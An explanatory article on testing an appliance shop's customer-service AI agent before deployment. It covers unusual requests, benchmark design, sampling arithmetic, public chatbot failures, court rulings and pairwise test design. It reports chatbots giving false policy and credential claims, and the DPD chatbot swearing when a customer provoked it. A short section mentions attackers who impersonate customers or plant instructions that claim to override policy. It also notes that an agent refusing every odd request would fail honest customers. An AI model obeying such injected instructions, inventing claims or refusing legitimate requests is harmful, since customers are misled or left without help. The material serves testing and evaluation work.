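# Testing an AI Customer-Service Agent on Unusual Requests Before Deployment

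## Customer-service agents, trial periods and unusual requests

A customer-service AI agent is a language model that converses with customers and can also use software tools to act on a company's records, such as by looking up an order or issuing a refund. Earlier chatbots mostly answered questions or explained a policy. Chen, Liu and Yu (2026) point out in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* that while a chatbot's mistake is a wrong answer, an agent's can be a wrong refund or a cancelled order. Companies therefore usually try an agent out before letting customers depend on it. What they learn depends on which requests they include in the trial, and often these are just the ones they built the agent to handle.

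### The appliance shop's agent

In this invented but typical example, an online shop that sells home appliances wants an agent to run its chat window. The agent uses a language model that the shop rents from an AI developer and did not train. The model receives a few pages of written policy, in plain language, that explain who may return what, within how many days, and where the refund goes. A product catalogue lists the price, stock and status of every appliance (on sale, out of stock, discontinued), and order records link each purchase to a customer, an address, a payment method and a delivery status.

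The model reaches the catalogue and the records only through tools, which are small programs that it calls by name. Some tools, such as the order lookup, only read information, while others, such as the refund tool, write, meaning that they change a record. Chen and colleagues reserve their extra checks for writes because a wrong write can be hard to undo. The handover tool passes the conversation, with the facts gathered so far, to a human employee.

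In an ordinary request, a customer asks to return a kettle that came on Tuesday because it is too big for her kitchen, and gives her email address and order number. The agent calls the customer lookup with the email address and gets a customer number. It then calls the order lookup and finds one kettle, £45, delivered to that customer four days ago. Under the policy, customers can return unused small appliances within thirty days, refunds go to the original card, and the agent must get a clear yes before it changes anything. The agent tells her the refund amount and the card and asks whether to go ahead. After she agrees, it calls the return tool with the order number, item number and payment method. The tool's code checks that the order exists and that its status is "delivered", changes the status to "return requested" and reports success. The agent then sends her the shipping instructions.

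The code in this example enforces the "delivered" status. Only the written policy sets the thirty-day limit and requires the customer's yes, and the return tool would run even if the agent ignored both. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for such agents, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule. Its simulated airline divides the rules in the same way. The software rejects a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but the agent has to work out the baggage allowance from the policy and enter the number of paid bags itself. Many of the errors that a trial should catch are actions that the tools permit but the policy doesn't.

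### The trial period and its forms

A trial period, or probation, is the limited use of an agent, under test or supervision, to decide whether to deploy it. The shop must decide whether the agent may issue refunds without an employee watching and, if so, whether it may do this for every request type or only for some. A request type is a group of requests that the shop counts and judges together, such as returns of small appliances.

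The cheapest form of trial is a set of test conversations. Employees or a second language model play the customer and make requests to the agent, which works on a copy of the records. Because the shop chooses the requests, it can include any it thinks of and know the right outcomes in advance, but the trial will miss requests it doesn't anticipate.

Alternatively, the agent can draft answers for staff to correct and send. The requests then come from real customers and include unusual ones, but employees fix the agent's mistakes before customers see them. If the agent misreads a message and an employee rewrites the draft, the shop just records another satisfied customer, unless someone counts the rewrites. If employees issue refunds by hand, the trial also doesn't test how the agent uses the refund tool. In their review of earlier research, Chen and colleagues distinguish studies of AI that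 makes support workers more productive from studies of agents that complete tasks themselves, with humans stepping in when something goes wrong. A good result with drafts is evidence that the agent helps staff, but the shop is deciding whether to let it handle requests itself.

The most realistic form of trial gives the agent a small share of live customers, which the shop may then increase in steps (a staged release). Both the requests and the agent's writes are real. But most customers make ordinary requests, so a couple of weeks at a small share may bring only one question about a discontinued dishwasher, or none.

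### Where the oddity lies

The dishwasher question is an off-path request, which is a genuine customer's request that is unusual in its content, its wording or the state of the records behind it. An ordinary request, such as the kettle return, is of a common type that the shop designed the agent to handle, rests on true assumptions and comes with complete information.

The dishwasher request is unusual in its content. A customer wants to order a second dishwasher of the model she bought six years ago, and asks when it could arrive. The shop has since stopped selling that model. She wrongly assumes that it is still on sale, and an agent that immediately discusses delivery dates has accepted her assumption.

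An ordinary request can be worded unusually. Suppose the owner of the kettle wants to return it but writes only that it is lovely but will never fit under the cupboard. Or suppose she writes in a dialect that none of the shop's testers speak. The right outcome is still a refund to the card after a clear yes, and the test is whether the agent does this. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people carried out retail tasks from τ-bench with an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English.

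Unusual records are harder to watch for, because the customer's message doesn't reveal them. A customer named Susan Clarke asks, in standard English, to return a toaster. She has forgotten which email address she used, so the agent searches by name and postcode and finds two Susan Clarkes, a mother and a daughter. Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they built a filter to find retail conversations that needed more care. The difficulty was sometimes in the customer's first message, but more often it emerged later, for example from a retrieved record, a limit on availability or a change of mind just before the agent wrote to the database.

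They looked for requests that involve conflict, as when a customer wants an exchange if the item is in stock and a refund otherwise. Such a request is difficult, but it isn't necessarily off-path, because a shop may get it every day and may have designed the agent for it. The dishwasher question is off-path, but it is easy once the agent has looked at the catalogue, and it need not involve any write. A trial can therefore be full of difficult requests and contain no off-path ones. Off-path requests also differ from edge cases, which are situations at or beyond the limits the designers had in mind, such as a return on the thirtieth day. An off-path request need not come near any such limit.

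Sometimes a request is unusual because its wording doesn't match the company's records. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapted τ-bench for Japanese and compared the result with a version that was little more than a machine translation. In the machine-translated version, the simulated customers gave their names in katakana, a Japanese script, while the database still held them in English spelling, so lookups failed even though neither spelling was wrong. The appliance shop would have the same problem with a customer who types "Mueller" when her record reads "Müller".

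### Out of which distribution?

Engineers often call unusual requests "out-of-distribution", meaning that they differ from the inputs in a reference set. Testers can't check whether a request is out-of-distribution until someone specifies that set.

Whether the dishwasher question is unusual depends on the reference set. The text on which the developer trained the language model very probably contains similar questions, because people have been asking about discontinued appliances on the internet for decades. The question may well be common among the shop's customers too, since appliances last a long time and people like to replace them with the same thing. But if an employee wrote the shop's test cases with the current catalogue open, the question is missing from them. Those test cases are the relevant reference set for judging what the trial result covers.

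Such gaps arise easily because the people who build an agent tend to write its tests from the same understanding of the business. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) observed this in *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, where the builders were AI systems. Each system had to build a complete customer-service agent from a company's handbooks, transcripts and spreadsheets, and in some tasks it could also question a simulated client. The final evaluation was hidden, so builders had to write their own test conversations to get feedback. The strongest builder, Claude Opus 5, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the hidden evaluation conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference written by experts. Shi and colleagues list several causes, including self-written tests that repeated the builder's blind spots, shallow reading of the records and failure to ask the client, so the 58-point gap does not measure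 the harm done by bad tests alone. They think human developers fail in similar ways, which seems plausible, but their experiment tested only AI builders.

A tester can also make the opposite error and treat a test case as new when it was in the model's training data. Because the τ-bench tasks are public, Shi and colleagues worried that a builder could reproduce the rules from its training data, so they renamed the airline and the retailer and replaced every value in their policies. A shop that copies its test cases from a public source has the same reason to change the details.

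### Honest customers and attackers

The requests discussed so far come from people who want what they ask for, but other people try to make the agent misbehave, for example by impersonating a customer or inserting instructions that claim to override the policy. Both kinds of people can send the same opening message. A woman who writes that the oven is on her mother's account, that her mother is in hospital, and that she would like the refund on her own card may be telling the truth or trying to steal the money.

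The two possibilities still need different tests. For the honest daughter, the shop wants to know whether the agent explains what it can and cannot do and arranges a handover. How much a failure matters depends partly on how many customers are in her position. An attacker rewords the message after each refusal and needs only one success, which he can then repeat. A test for attacks therefore has to search for the worst case, with many attempts by someone trying to get past the agent. Average performance on honest requests reveals little about that worst case. Resistance to attack also doesn't show that honest customers get help, since an agent that refused every odd request would resist most attackers but never help the daughter.

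### τ-bench as a model for the tests

The design of τ-bench is the natural starting point for testing requests from honest customers. Its retail domain has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, a written policy, and 15 tools, seven of which change records. A language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent never sees. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the one that a correct solution would have produced. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers are an unreliable stand-in for real people.

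In one task published by Yao and colleagues, the customer is Mei Davis, who is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows a delivered order only one return or one exchange, so she cannot have both. According to her script, she then wants whichever saves her more money, and wants to know both amounts. The agent passes only if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and its messages contain 54.04 and 41.64. The score is the product of these two checks, each worth 0 or 1. Repeated runs of a task give pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs.

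Comparing databases is quick and requires little judgement, but it misses some faults. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could break the policy by returning the bottle without waiting for the customer to confirm, and still pass. The method also depends on every task having exactly one right final state. To achieve this, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and rewrote ambiguous scripts. Yano and colleagues still judged about a tenth of the airline and retail tasks invalid. Some scripts did not specify which of several payment cards the customer wanted to use, so a correct answer was a matter of luck.

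The current version is τ³-bench. According to Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, it was released on 18 March 2026, and its predecessor, τ²-bench, in June 2025. τ²-bench added phone support in which the customer also has to act, for instance by changing a setting on her device. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, also builds customer-service agents. Its announcement of *𝜏³-Bench* lists a banking domain with 698 internal documents, tests of spoken conversation, and corrections to the older tasks. The reference list of *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) shows that the code is still in a repository named tau2-bench, so the repository's name does not reliably indicate the version.

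The appliance shop can borrow the design, but the tasks would not help it much. *CAST* (2026) summarises the 115 retail tasks as covering cancellations, returns, exchanges, address changes and requests for information, all of which the shop would have tried anyway. To test the agent on unusual requests, the shop has to change one part of the design. It can have the simulated customer ask for a discontinued dishwasher, keep the kettle return but rewrite the script in dialect, or keep the script and add a second Susan Clarke to the database.

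The rule of one correct final state is harder to keep. If the dishwasher has been discontinued, the agent might offer the successor model or hand the conversation over, and the shop may accept either. Besides the customer's situation and the records behind it, the shop's test cases therefore need a list of correct outcomes and a list of outcomes the agent must never produce, such as an order for the discontinued machine.

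## What a trial on easy requests fails to show

Suppose the appliance shop gives its agent a share of live customers, and employees mark 94.2% of the conversations as successes. Ordinary requests are so common that they almost entirely determine this figure, so the agent could be failing most of the off-path requests even though the result looks good enough for a launch.

### A small group in a large average

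In an invented example, 95% of conversations are ordinary and the agent succeeds in 97% of them. The other 5% are off-path, and it succeeds in 40% of those. Overall success is then 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.9415, or 94.2%. The example shows how the failures divide up over 10,000 conversations.

| Requests | Conversations | Success rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 97% | 285 |
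| Off-path | 500 | 40% | 300 |
| All | 10,000 | 94.2% | 585 |

Off-path requests make up one conversation in twenty but account for more than half of the failures. An agent that failed all of them would still score about 92% overall, and one that handled them as well as ordinary requests would score 97%. That gap is less than five points, and in a trial of 200 conversations, luck alone can easily move the score by two or three points in either direction.

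This dilution can also make a worse agent look better. Suppose the shop rewrites the agent's instructions, and success on ordinary requests rises to 98.5% while success on off-path requests halves to 20%. The overall score rises from 94.2% to 94.6%, even though the number of customers with an off-path request who don't get what they need increases from 300 to 400.

The shop can avoid this by reporting a separate success rate for each request type. (How much each type should count depends on how often customers need it and how much a failure harms them.) But it can only report rates for the types that appear in the trial.

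### Request types that never turn up

If questions about discontinued products make up 0.5% of the shop's traffic, a trial of 200 randomly chosen conversations has a 0.995^200, or about 37%, chance of including none. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the shop needs 598 conversations, the smallest n for which 0.995^n is below 0.05.

Even that gives only one example, which the agent may happen to get right. If it fails 60% of these questions, only 0.3% of all conversations are failures of this type, and a trial of 200 has a 55% chance of containing none. After launch, the shop would have about 30 such failures among its 10,000 conversations each month.

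The shop also gets more than one type of rare request. If its 5% of off-path traffic consists of ten equally common types, a random trial of 200 conversations will miss three or four of them on average, and has only about a 1% chance of including all ten. The shop can therefore be almost certain that its trial missed at least one type, without knowing which.

These calculations assume that each trial conversation is drawn at random from the traffic the agent will later receive. In real trials, the conversations are seldom a random sample, and they tend to be easier than that later traffic.

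### How trials get easier than the job

A cautious shop might start by sending the agent only simple tickets, such as those from customers who clicked "return an item" and entered a valid order number. This protects customers during the trial, but it may cut the share of questions about discontinued products from 0.5% to zero, in which case even 5,000 conversations won't include one. The trial's results apply only to the kinds of tickets the shop selected. If the shop removes the filter at launch, the agent will handle a mix of requests it wasn't tested on.

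Employees who test the agent make a similar selection without meaning to. They know the names in the catalogue and have the order number ready, and after a few days they know which phrasings confuse the agent. Forrester, a research firm, warns that volunteer testers may be over-eager and unlike the average user, and suggests choosing the group carefully or asking testers to adopt a persona. An employee using a persona can easily pretend to have lost an order number, but would probably find it harder to pretend not to know what the shop sells.

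Even a very large staff trial can have this problem. The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths planned two months of testing by its 200,000 staff before releasing a new version of its assistant, Olive, to shoppers in July, according to iTnews' *Woolworths to remake its 'Everyday' chatbot into an agentic loyalty assistant*. Many of those employees presumably shop at Woolworths too, and a group that large will think of requests that a small team wouldn't. But they still know how the company works and speak enough English to be employed there.

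Vendor demonstrations are even easier, because the vendor writes both the questions and the records. The database has only one customer named Susan Clarke, and every product a customer mentions is in stock. Such a demonstration can show that the agent is able to issue a refund, but the shop learns little about how often the agent will do so correctly.

A two-week trial in October also misses seasonal requests, such as returning unwanted Christmas presents without receipts or buying fans in a heatwave. Questions about a particular dishwasher may start only when the shop stops selling it. Adding more conversations from the same fortnight doesn't fix this, because the 598 conversations in the calculation above have to come from the whole period the shop cares about.

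Repairs can also make a fair trial misleading. Suppose the team runs 50 test cases, sees ten failures, adds a sentence to the agent's instructions for each failure, and reruns the same 50, which all pass. The rerun is useful because it confirms that the repairs work on those ten cases and broke none of the others. Forrester recommends keeping a fixed "golden set" of prompts and ideal answers for this purpose. But the team wrote the new sentences to fix failures in these same cases, so 50 out of 50 is no longer an estimate of how the agent will do on requests the team hasn't seen. The team needs fresh cases to estimate that.

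### Four public failures

Publicised failures help testers decide what a test should contain. They are weak evidence of how well a company tested beforehand, because it can test carefully and still miss a rare error, or break a working system after the trial.

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of their ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The decision doesn't show whether the chatbot used a language model or whether the airline had ever tried the question, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about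 the nature of its chatbot and the tribunal didn't discuss testing. A tester could have caught the error by asking a plain question about bereavement fares and comparing the reply with the policy page, but would have missed it by checking only whether the reply was polite and relevant.

The British parcel company DPD had a different kind of failure in January 2024. According to an article from The Conversation in Mint, a customer who couldn't get help with a missing parcel asked the chatbot to write a poem criticising the company, and then to swear. It did both, the exchange spread on social media, and DPD soon disabled the chatbot. The article attributes this and the Air Canada case to launches "without adequate oversight", but its only evidence is the failures themselves, so what DPD tested remains unknown. One relevant test would have been an honest customer whose parcel the chatbot cannot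 find, with a handover as the correct outcome. Another would have been a provocation, which belongs with the tests for attacks. The DPD customer began with an honest request, and might not have provoked the chatbot if someone had found his parcel.

In February 2026, callers to Woolworths reported that Olive was talking about its mother. One said this began after Olive asked for a date of birth, according to RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026). The Robin Report's *Woolworths’ Chatbot Went Rogue* includes a statement in which the company explained that a team member had written the responses about birthdays several years earlier. The Mint article, which also mentions wrong prices for basic items, describes Olive as a language model. However, iTnews describes Olive before its upgrade as a "deterministic chat and voice bot", so the remarks about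 a mother probably came from an old script and are poor evidence about modern agents. The reports don't show whether Woolworths had tested that script. Testing it again required only an ordinary call in which the tester gave a date of birth when asked and kept listening. To check the prices, the tester would also need that day's price list.

For months, callers to the Washington State Department of Licensing who pressed 2 for Spanish heard English in a strong Spanish accent, according to the Associated Press report *Washington roasted for using AI feature with heavily accented English* (Attanasio, 2026). The system was a phone menu rather than an agent that acts on records. It gave the wait time, for instance, as less than "tres" minutes. AP journalists reproduced the voice with Amazon's text-to-speech software by selecting a voice that mimics Castilian Spanish.

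The department blamed a configuration change by its own staff, according to StateScoop's *Washington state agency removes AI with Spanish-accented English from phone system*. StateScoop asked the state's IT bureau why nobody had caught the error before it went live, and got no immediate answer. If the change came after a successful test, that test may have been good. To catch the fault, a Spanish speaker would have had to press 2 and listen, and repeat this after every configuration change.

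The requests in the Air Canada, Olive and Washington cases were not especially strange. In the Air Canada case, the reply sounded right, and only a comparison with the policy revealed the error. In the Washington case, anyone who chose Spanish would have noticed the problem at once.

### Liability for one wrong answer

A customer can sue over a single conversation, even if the company has a 94.2% success rate and considers the remaining failures tolerable. Two courts have shown little sympathy for companies that tried to deny responsibility for their chatbots.

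Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The legal standard was reasonable care, so evidence of thorough testing might have helped the airline. The airline instead argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page.

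On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against a cosmetic treatment company in a case brought by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment. The company's two managing directors were doctors with no specialist qualification. When someone asked the company's chatbot whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it answered yes. When asked which specialist title they held, it gave one that doesn't exist. Both sides agreed that the company's website texts and FAQs contained no such claim. A shop therefore has to put such questions to its agent and read the answers, because proofreading the documents behind it isn't enough.

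The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could have foreseen its answers. The court treated the chatbot as a technical tool under the company's control and its answers as the company's own commercial conduct. On that reasoning, careful testing would not have been a defence against the order to stop. The court added that the company would have lost even under the more lenient rules the company relied on. Prospective patients obviously want to know whether a doctor is a specialist, and the company could reasonably have made sure the chatbot answered that correctly before launching it. The judges left open which rule would apply if a user provoked a false answer with a slanted question. They didn't consider the questions in this case slanted, although asking which title the doctors held assumes that the doctors held one.

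After the association's complaint, the company told the chatbot to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word "Facharzt" (specialist), and added a filter that suppressed the word in replies. The court took the ease of this repair as proof that the company could have prevented the error. The repair fits the known cases, so the chatbot would now pass a test that used the original questions, but that test would not show how it answers a patient who asks about the doctors' surgical training in other words.

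The law is not settled. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reported in June that the Hamm ruling wasn't final and that the company could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That month, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States, though a 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

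In January 2026 China's Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a related claim against an AI developer. A man named Liang had asked the developer's system about a university, and it invented a campus and then offered him compensation if it was wrong. According to Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that the system could not make binding declarations and that the developer had not authorised it to speak for the company. The judgment is final, and Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault, as the law firm Gowling WLG explains. Liang was using a general-purpose system to ask about a university unconnected to the developer. A shop that puts an agent on its own website to handle refunds would find it harder to argue that it had not authorised the agent to speak for it.

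Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* concludes that a company has to ask what it has made the chatbot available to say and do, as well as whether the error rate is low enough. A chatbot can also describe a policy correctly but misapply it to a particular customer. The appliance shop's agent might state the thirty-day limit correctly but count the days from an order placed by a different Susan Clarke.

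### Live traffic as the fairest sample

A manager could object that invented test cases are artificial and that real customers are the fairest sample, because they ask for what they actually want, in their own words, with common and rare requests in realistic proportions. The manager could add that staff can handle the occasional mistake. Forrester also considers users the ultimate test, and suggests a limited release if a company can't assemble a group of volunteers.

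The manager is right about many errors. Watching real traffic is an inexpensive and accurate way to find errors that are frequent, visible and easy to reverse. Suppose the agent sends a broken link for return labels in one conversation out of fifty. A live trial of 200 conversations has a 98% chance of including at least one such error. The customer notices within a minute and writes back, an employee sends a working link, and little harm is done. Live customers will also send requests that nobody at the shop would have invented.

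An error can be obvious to callers and still go uncorrected. In Washington, the error was audible on every affected call, yet it lasted for months. Maya Edwards, whose husband had chosen the Spanish option, first posted a video of it on 29 July 2025, but it drew little attention. *Washington state couple seeks licensing help in Spanish* (Carrillo-Casas, 2026) reports that more than a million people watched the video after she posted it again in February 2026. The department publicly acknowledged the problem only after that. Edwards's husband is bilingual and had chosen Spanish because the English queue was long. Callers who needed Spanish were worse off, and probably also less able to complain to an agency that answered them in English.

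Staff may not notice an error even when they speak to the customer. Moffatt phoned Air Canada the same day as the chat to ask about the size of the discount, and the tribunal saw no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule on late applications. The airline acknowledged the chatbot's "misleading words" almost three months later, on 8 February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot.

The appliance shop could have employees read a random 5% of conversations. If the agent mishandled 30 questions about discontinued products in a month, the employees would read one or two of them on average, and there is a 21% chance they would read none. They would also have to recognise the failure, which is hard because a friendly message promising a discontinued dishwasher for Thursday looks like good service unless they check the catalogue.

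Some errors are also hard to reverse. The shop can reactivate an order that the agent cancelled by mistake, if the item is still in stock. Getting back a refund that went to the wrong person is harder. Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare, but he had taken the flights months before the airline decided to update its chatbot. A staged release limits how many customers such an error affects, but the error still harms those customers.

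Live traffic is therefore a good source of new request types, and the shop can turn each one into a test case for the next version. But it is a slow way to measure how the agent handles a rare type of request. An employee working with a copy of the records can put fifty variants of the discontinued-dishwasher question to the agent in an afternoon. If that question makes up 0.5% of traffic, the shop would need about 10,000 live conversations to collect fifty examples.

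## Choosing which unusual requests to test

An employee can try fifty requests on a copy of the records in an afternoon, but someone must first choose them. Many will come from the shop's own records. The shop needs a more systematic method to find requests that no customer has made yet or that nobody wrote down.

### Requests the shop already has on record

Escalated tickets, which front-line staff passed to someone more senior, are the obvious place to start. They usually contain the customer's own words and the order in question. But they include only requests that an employee recognised as difficult, so they leave out cases where an employee confidently gave a wrong answer, for example about a discontinued dishwasher.

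Complaints reveal only some of those wrong answers, because they come from customers who noticed the error and cared enough to write. A customer who doesn't know the policy entitled her to a refund won't complain about not getting one. As in Washington, the people worst served may also be the least able to complain.

The log of searches that returned no results shows what customers call products, such as the model number of a discontinued dishwasher or the everyday name of a product that the catalogue lists under a trade term. It doesn't show what customers wanted to do with the product, and it leaves out searches that returned the wrong product.

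The shop can use catalogue changes to write test cases before any customer sends the request. Whenever the shop discontinues, renames or recalls an appliance, a tester can add a request that assumes nothing has changed. Catalogue changes don't help testers write cases about unusual wording or muddled customer records.

Questions that staff ask each other, such as whether a refund can go to an expired card, point to gaps in the written policy, which is all the agent has to rely on. Experienced employees don't ask about exceptions they know by heart, so a tester may have to sit with one for a day to collect those.

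For each request, the tester should note the customer's aim, the wording and the state of the records. The employee's reply can suggest the correct outcome, but the employee may have been wrong.

### Customers who gave up

All these sources miss customers who gave up, except for the few who left a failed search. A customer who opens the chat, can't find her order number and closes the window leaves at most an unfinished conversation, and one who goes to another shop without opening the chat leaves no record.

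People who give up are probably not typical customers. Suppose 100 customers ask to return something in plain terms, and another 100 ask in a way the old chatbot can't follow. If 10 of the first group and 60 of the second give up, the tickets will show 90 plain requests and 40 unusual ones. Unusual wording then appears to make up 31% of return requests, when the true share is half. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, also warns that usage records can be sparse for important groups of requests and that user feedback is selective.

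The shop can recover some of these cases. A tester can read conversations that stop just after the chatbot asked a question, or look for visitors who opened the returns page several times and returned nothing. It also helps to give a few people who have never used the shop a goal, such as getting rid of a kettle that is too big, and let them ask for help in their own words.

### Splitting requests into factors and levels

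The shop can list what the records lack by borrowing a technique from conventional software testing. In *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests*, Ostrand and Balcer (1988) start from a program's specification. The tester notes every property of the input or the system's state that could change how the program behaves, then divides each property into the kinds of value it can have. Testers now often call the properties "factors" and the kinds of value "levels". A test case takes one level from each factor. Ostrand and Balcer tell testers to include some levels that nobody would expect.

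If the shop also plans to let the agent answer emails and phone calls, its table might look like this:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Product status | on sale, out of stock, discontinued, upcoming |
| Wording | plain, indirect, dialect, misspelt |
| Channel | chat, email, phone |
| Records | complete, two matching customers, order missing |
| Customer's aim | buy, return, ask a question |

These levels give 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 combinations, some of which cannot occur. A caller can't misspell a word, and nobody can return an upcoming product, because the shop hasn't sold any yet. Each rule excludes 36 combinations, and three break both rules, so 363 remain.

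That is still a lot of conversations to write and check. Ostrand and Balcer had the same problem when testing a simple command that searches a file for a piece of text. Their table gave 1,944 combinations, and removing the contradictory ones left 678. They then assumed that certain errors, such as a missing file, look the same whatever else is in the command, and tested each of them once. This cut the list to 125, and treating three more conditions the same way cut it to 40.

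The assumption is reasonable for a missing file but risky for a language model, which may refuse to order a discontinued dishwasher when the customer asks plainly, yet place the order when she asks in dialect.

### Covering every pair with sixteen cases

A safer way to shorten the list is to include every pair of levels from different factors in at least one case. If the agent fails whenever a request about a discontinued product is in dialect, any case with both levels should expose the failure, whatever the levels of the other three factors are.

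The shop needs at least 16 cases for this, because each of the four product statuses must be tested with each of the four wordings. Sixteen are enough, since those in the table below include all 113 possible pairs and neither of the two impossible ones.

| Case | Product | Wording | Channel | Records | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on sale | plain | chat | complete | return |
| 2 | on sale | indirect | email | order missing | return |
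| 3 | on sale | dialect | phone | complete | ask |
| 4 | on sale | misspelt | email | two matches | buy |
| 5 | out of stock | plain | email | two matches | ask |
| 6 | out of stock | indirect | chat | complete | buy |
| 7 | out of stock | dialect | phone | order missing | return |
| 8 | out of stock | misspelt | chat | complete | ask |
| 9 | discontinued | plain | phone | order missing | buy |
| 10 | discontinued | indirect | chat | complete | ask |
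| 11 | discontinued | dialect | chat | two matches | return |
| 12 | discontinued | misspelt | email | two matches | return |
| 13 | upcoming | plain | chat | complete | buy |
| 14 | upcoming | indirect | phone | two matches | buy |
| 15 | upcoming | dialect | email | complete | buy |
| 16 | upcoming | misspelt | chat | order missing | ask |

Case 1 is the ordinary kettle return. In case 9, a woman phones to buy the discontinued dishwasher again, but the shop no longer has a record of her order from six years ago. In case 11, one of the two customers named Susan Clarke writes in dialect, asking to return a toaster that the shop has stopped selling.

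*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate such tables, including ACTS and PICT. The tester should exclude impossible pairs before generating the table, because deleting an impossible row afterwards also deletes the other pairs in that row, some of which may occur nowhere else.

The table contains only 151 of the 367 possible combinations of three levels, or 41%. Suppose a customer writes, "Same again, please, the old one has finally died", and the old one is the discontinued dishwasher. An agent might find the previous order and repeat it. That failure happens only when a discontinued product, indirect wording and a wish to buy occur together. The table tests each pair of these: indirect wording with buying in case 6, a discontinued product with buying in case 9, and a discontinued product with indirect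 wording in case 10. The agent could pass all three cases and still promise this customer a dishwasher that is no longer available. Covering every combination of three would take at least 48 cases, so a small team may prefer to add by hand the few that worry it most.

Passing a test once is also weaker evidence for a language model than for ordinary software. Ostrand and Balcer's method relies on one example of a level being about as good as another. However, Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues on LLaMA-2-13B, a fairly small and now old model, in which reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The shop will therefore need several versions of each important row ("How many cases to run and when to launch" covers how many).

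Combining levels can't produce a problem that depends on a factor missing from the table. Ostrand and Balcer's colleagues used the method on a large program, wrote 1,022 test cases and found 39 bugs. An independent group then tested the same program and found 19 more faults in the code. The shop's table has no factor for who is asking, so it can't produce the request from the daughter who wants the refund for her mother's oven on her own card. Cases from the records have to fill such gaps, and they may suggest a new factor.

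### Cases written by a language model

A language model can turn a row of the table into a customer's situation, a script and a set of records within seconds. If the tester instead asks it for a hundred unusual requests, many will probably be variations on a few ideas.

*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports that when GPT-6 Luna was asked for 100 sequences of tool calls that might occur in τ-bench's simulated airline, only 56 were distinct. The paper's own method produced 68 distinct sequences out of 100 of the same lengths. The comparison was run only once and looked at the order of tools rather than customers' messages, so it is weak evidence about how varied those messages would be.

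The TASTE method starts from the tools, whereas test authors normally think of a customer's story and then work out which tools would solve it, so they keep returning to the stories that come to mind. A simple statistical model generates sequences of tools, choosing each one based on the previous two, and a language model judges whether a real request could lead to each sequence. The statistical model learns from these judgements. Choosing tools at random produced plausible sequences 6.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the trained model.

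TASTE then groups 2,000 sequences by similarity and takes one from the middle of each group. A language model writes a customer and database records to fit each chosen sequence. An agent then attempts the task to check that it can be solved. As hints, the agent gets the correct tool calls in shuffled order, with some details blanked out. Finally, the language model makes the task harder, for example by making the customer vaguer or adding a decoy record, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants or a second person named Susan Clarke.

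Keren and colleagues used TASTE to build new tasks for the airline, retailer and phone company in τ²-bench. The 50 original airline tasks contained 30 different tool sequences, while the 50 new ones contained 50. The average edit distance between two sequences, meaning the number of changes needed to turn one into the other, rose by 124%. Part of that rise comes from length, because the average airline sequence grew from 2.8 tool calls to 11.4 and longer sequences have more room to differ. The share of distinct runs among all runs of two to six consecutive tools also rose, from 0.37 to 0.78. Length is less likely to explain this increase, because longer sequences would normally repeat themselves more.

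The new tasks were also harder for most agents. Gemini-3-Flash succeeded in 88% of the original retail tasks and 44% of the new ones when the same model played the customer. With GPT-5.2 as the customer, it succeeded in 87% and 55%. DeepSeek-3.1 scored 47% on both sets with Gemini-3-Flash as the customer. Keren and colleagues made the new tasks difficult on purpose, so the scores don't estimate how often the agents would fail real customers.

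The low scores don't seem to come from broken tasks. Keren and colleagues inspected the 15 tasks that no agent solved and judged all of them valid. The method is cheap, at about $10 per domain for the sequences and $2.50 for each finished task.

For the appliance shop, the main limitation is how TASTE defines coverage. It measures variety by the order in which tools are used and deliberately ignores differences in wording. It would treat a kettle return in plain English and the same return in dialect as one pattern, because both need the same tools. The discontinued-dishwasher question may need only a catalogue lookup, in which case TASTE would not distinguish it from any other question that needs only that lookup. *AgentAssay* (2026) points out a similar weakness in a simpler measure, the share of available tools that a test suite uses, which counts a tool as covered after a single trivial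 call.

The shop could therefore use sequences like TASTE's to find unfamiliar combinations of steps, and its own factor table to vary the wording and records. If a language model writes the cases, the tester can give it one row of the table at a time and discard any case that has the same aim and difficulty as an earlier one and similar wording.

### Weighting by use or by harm

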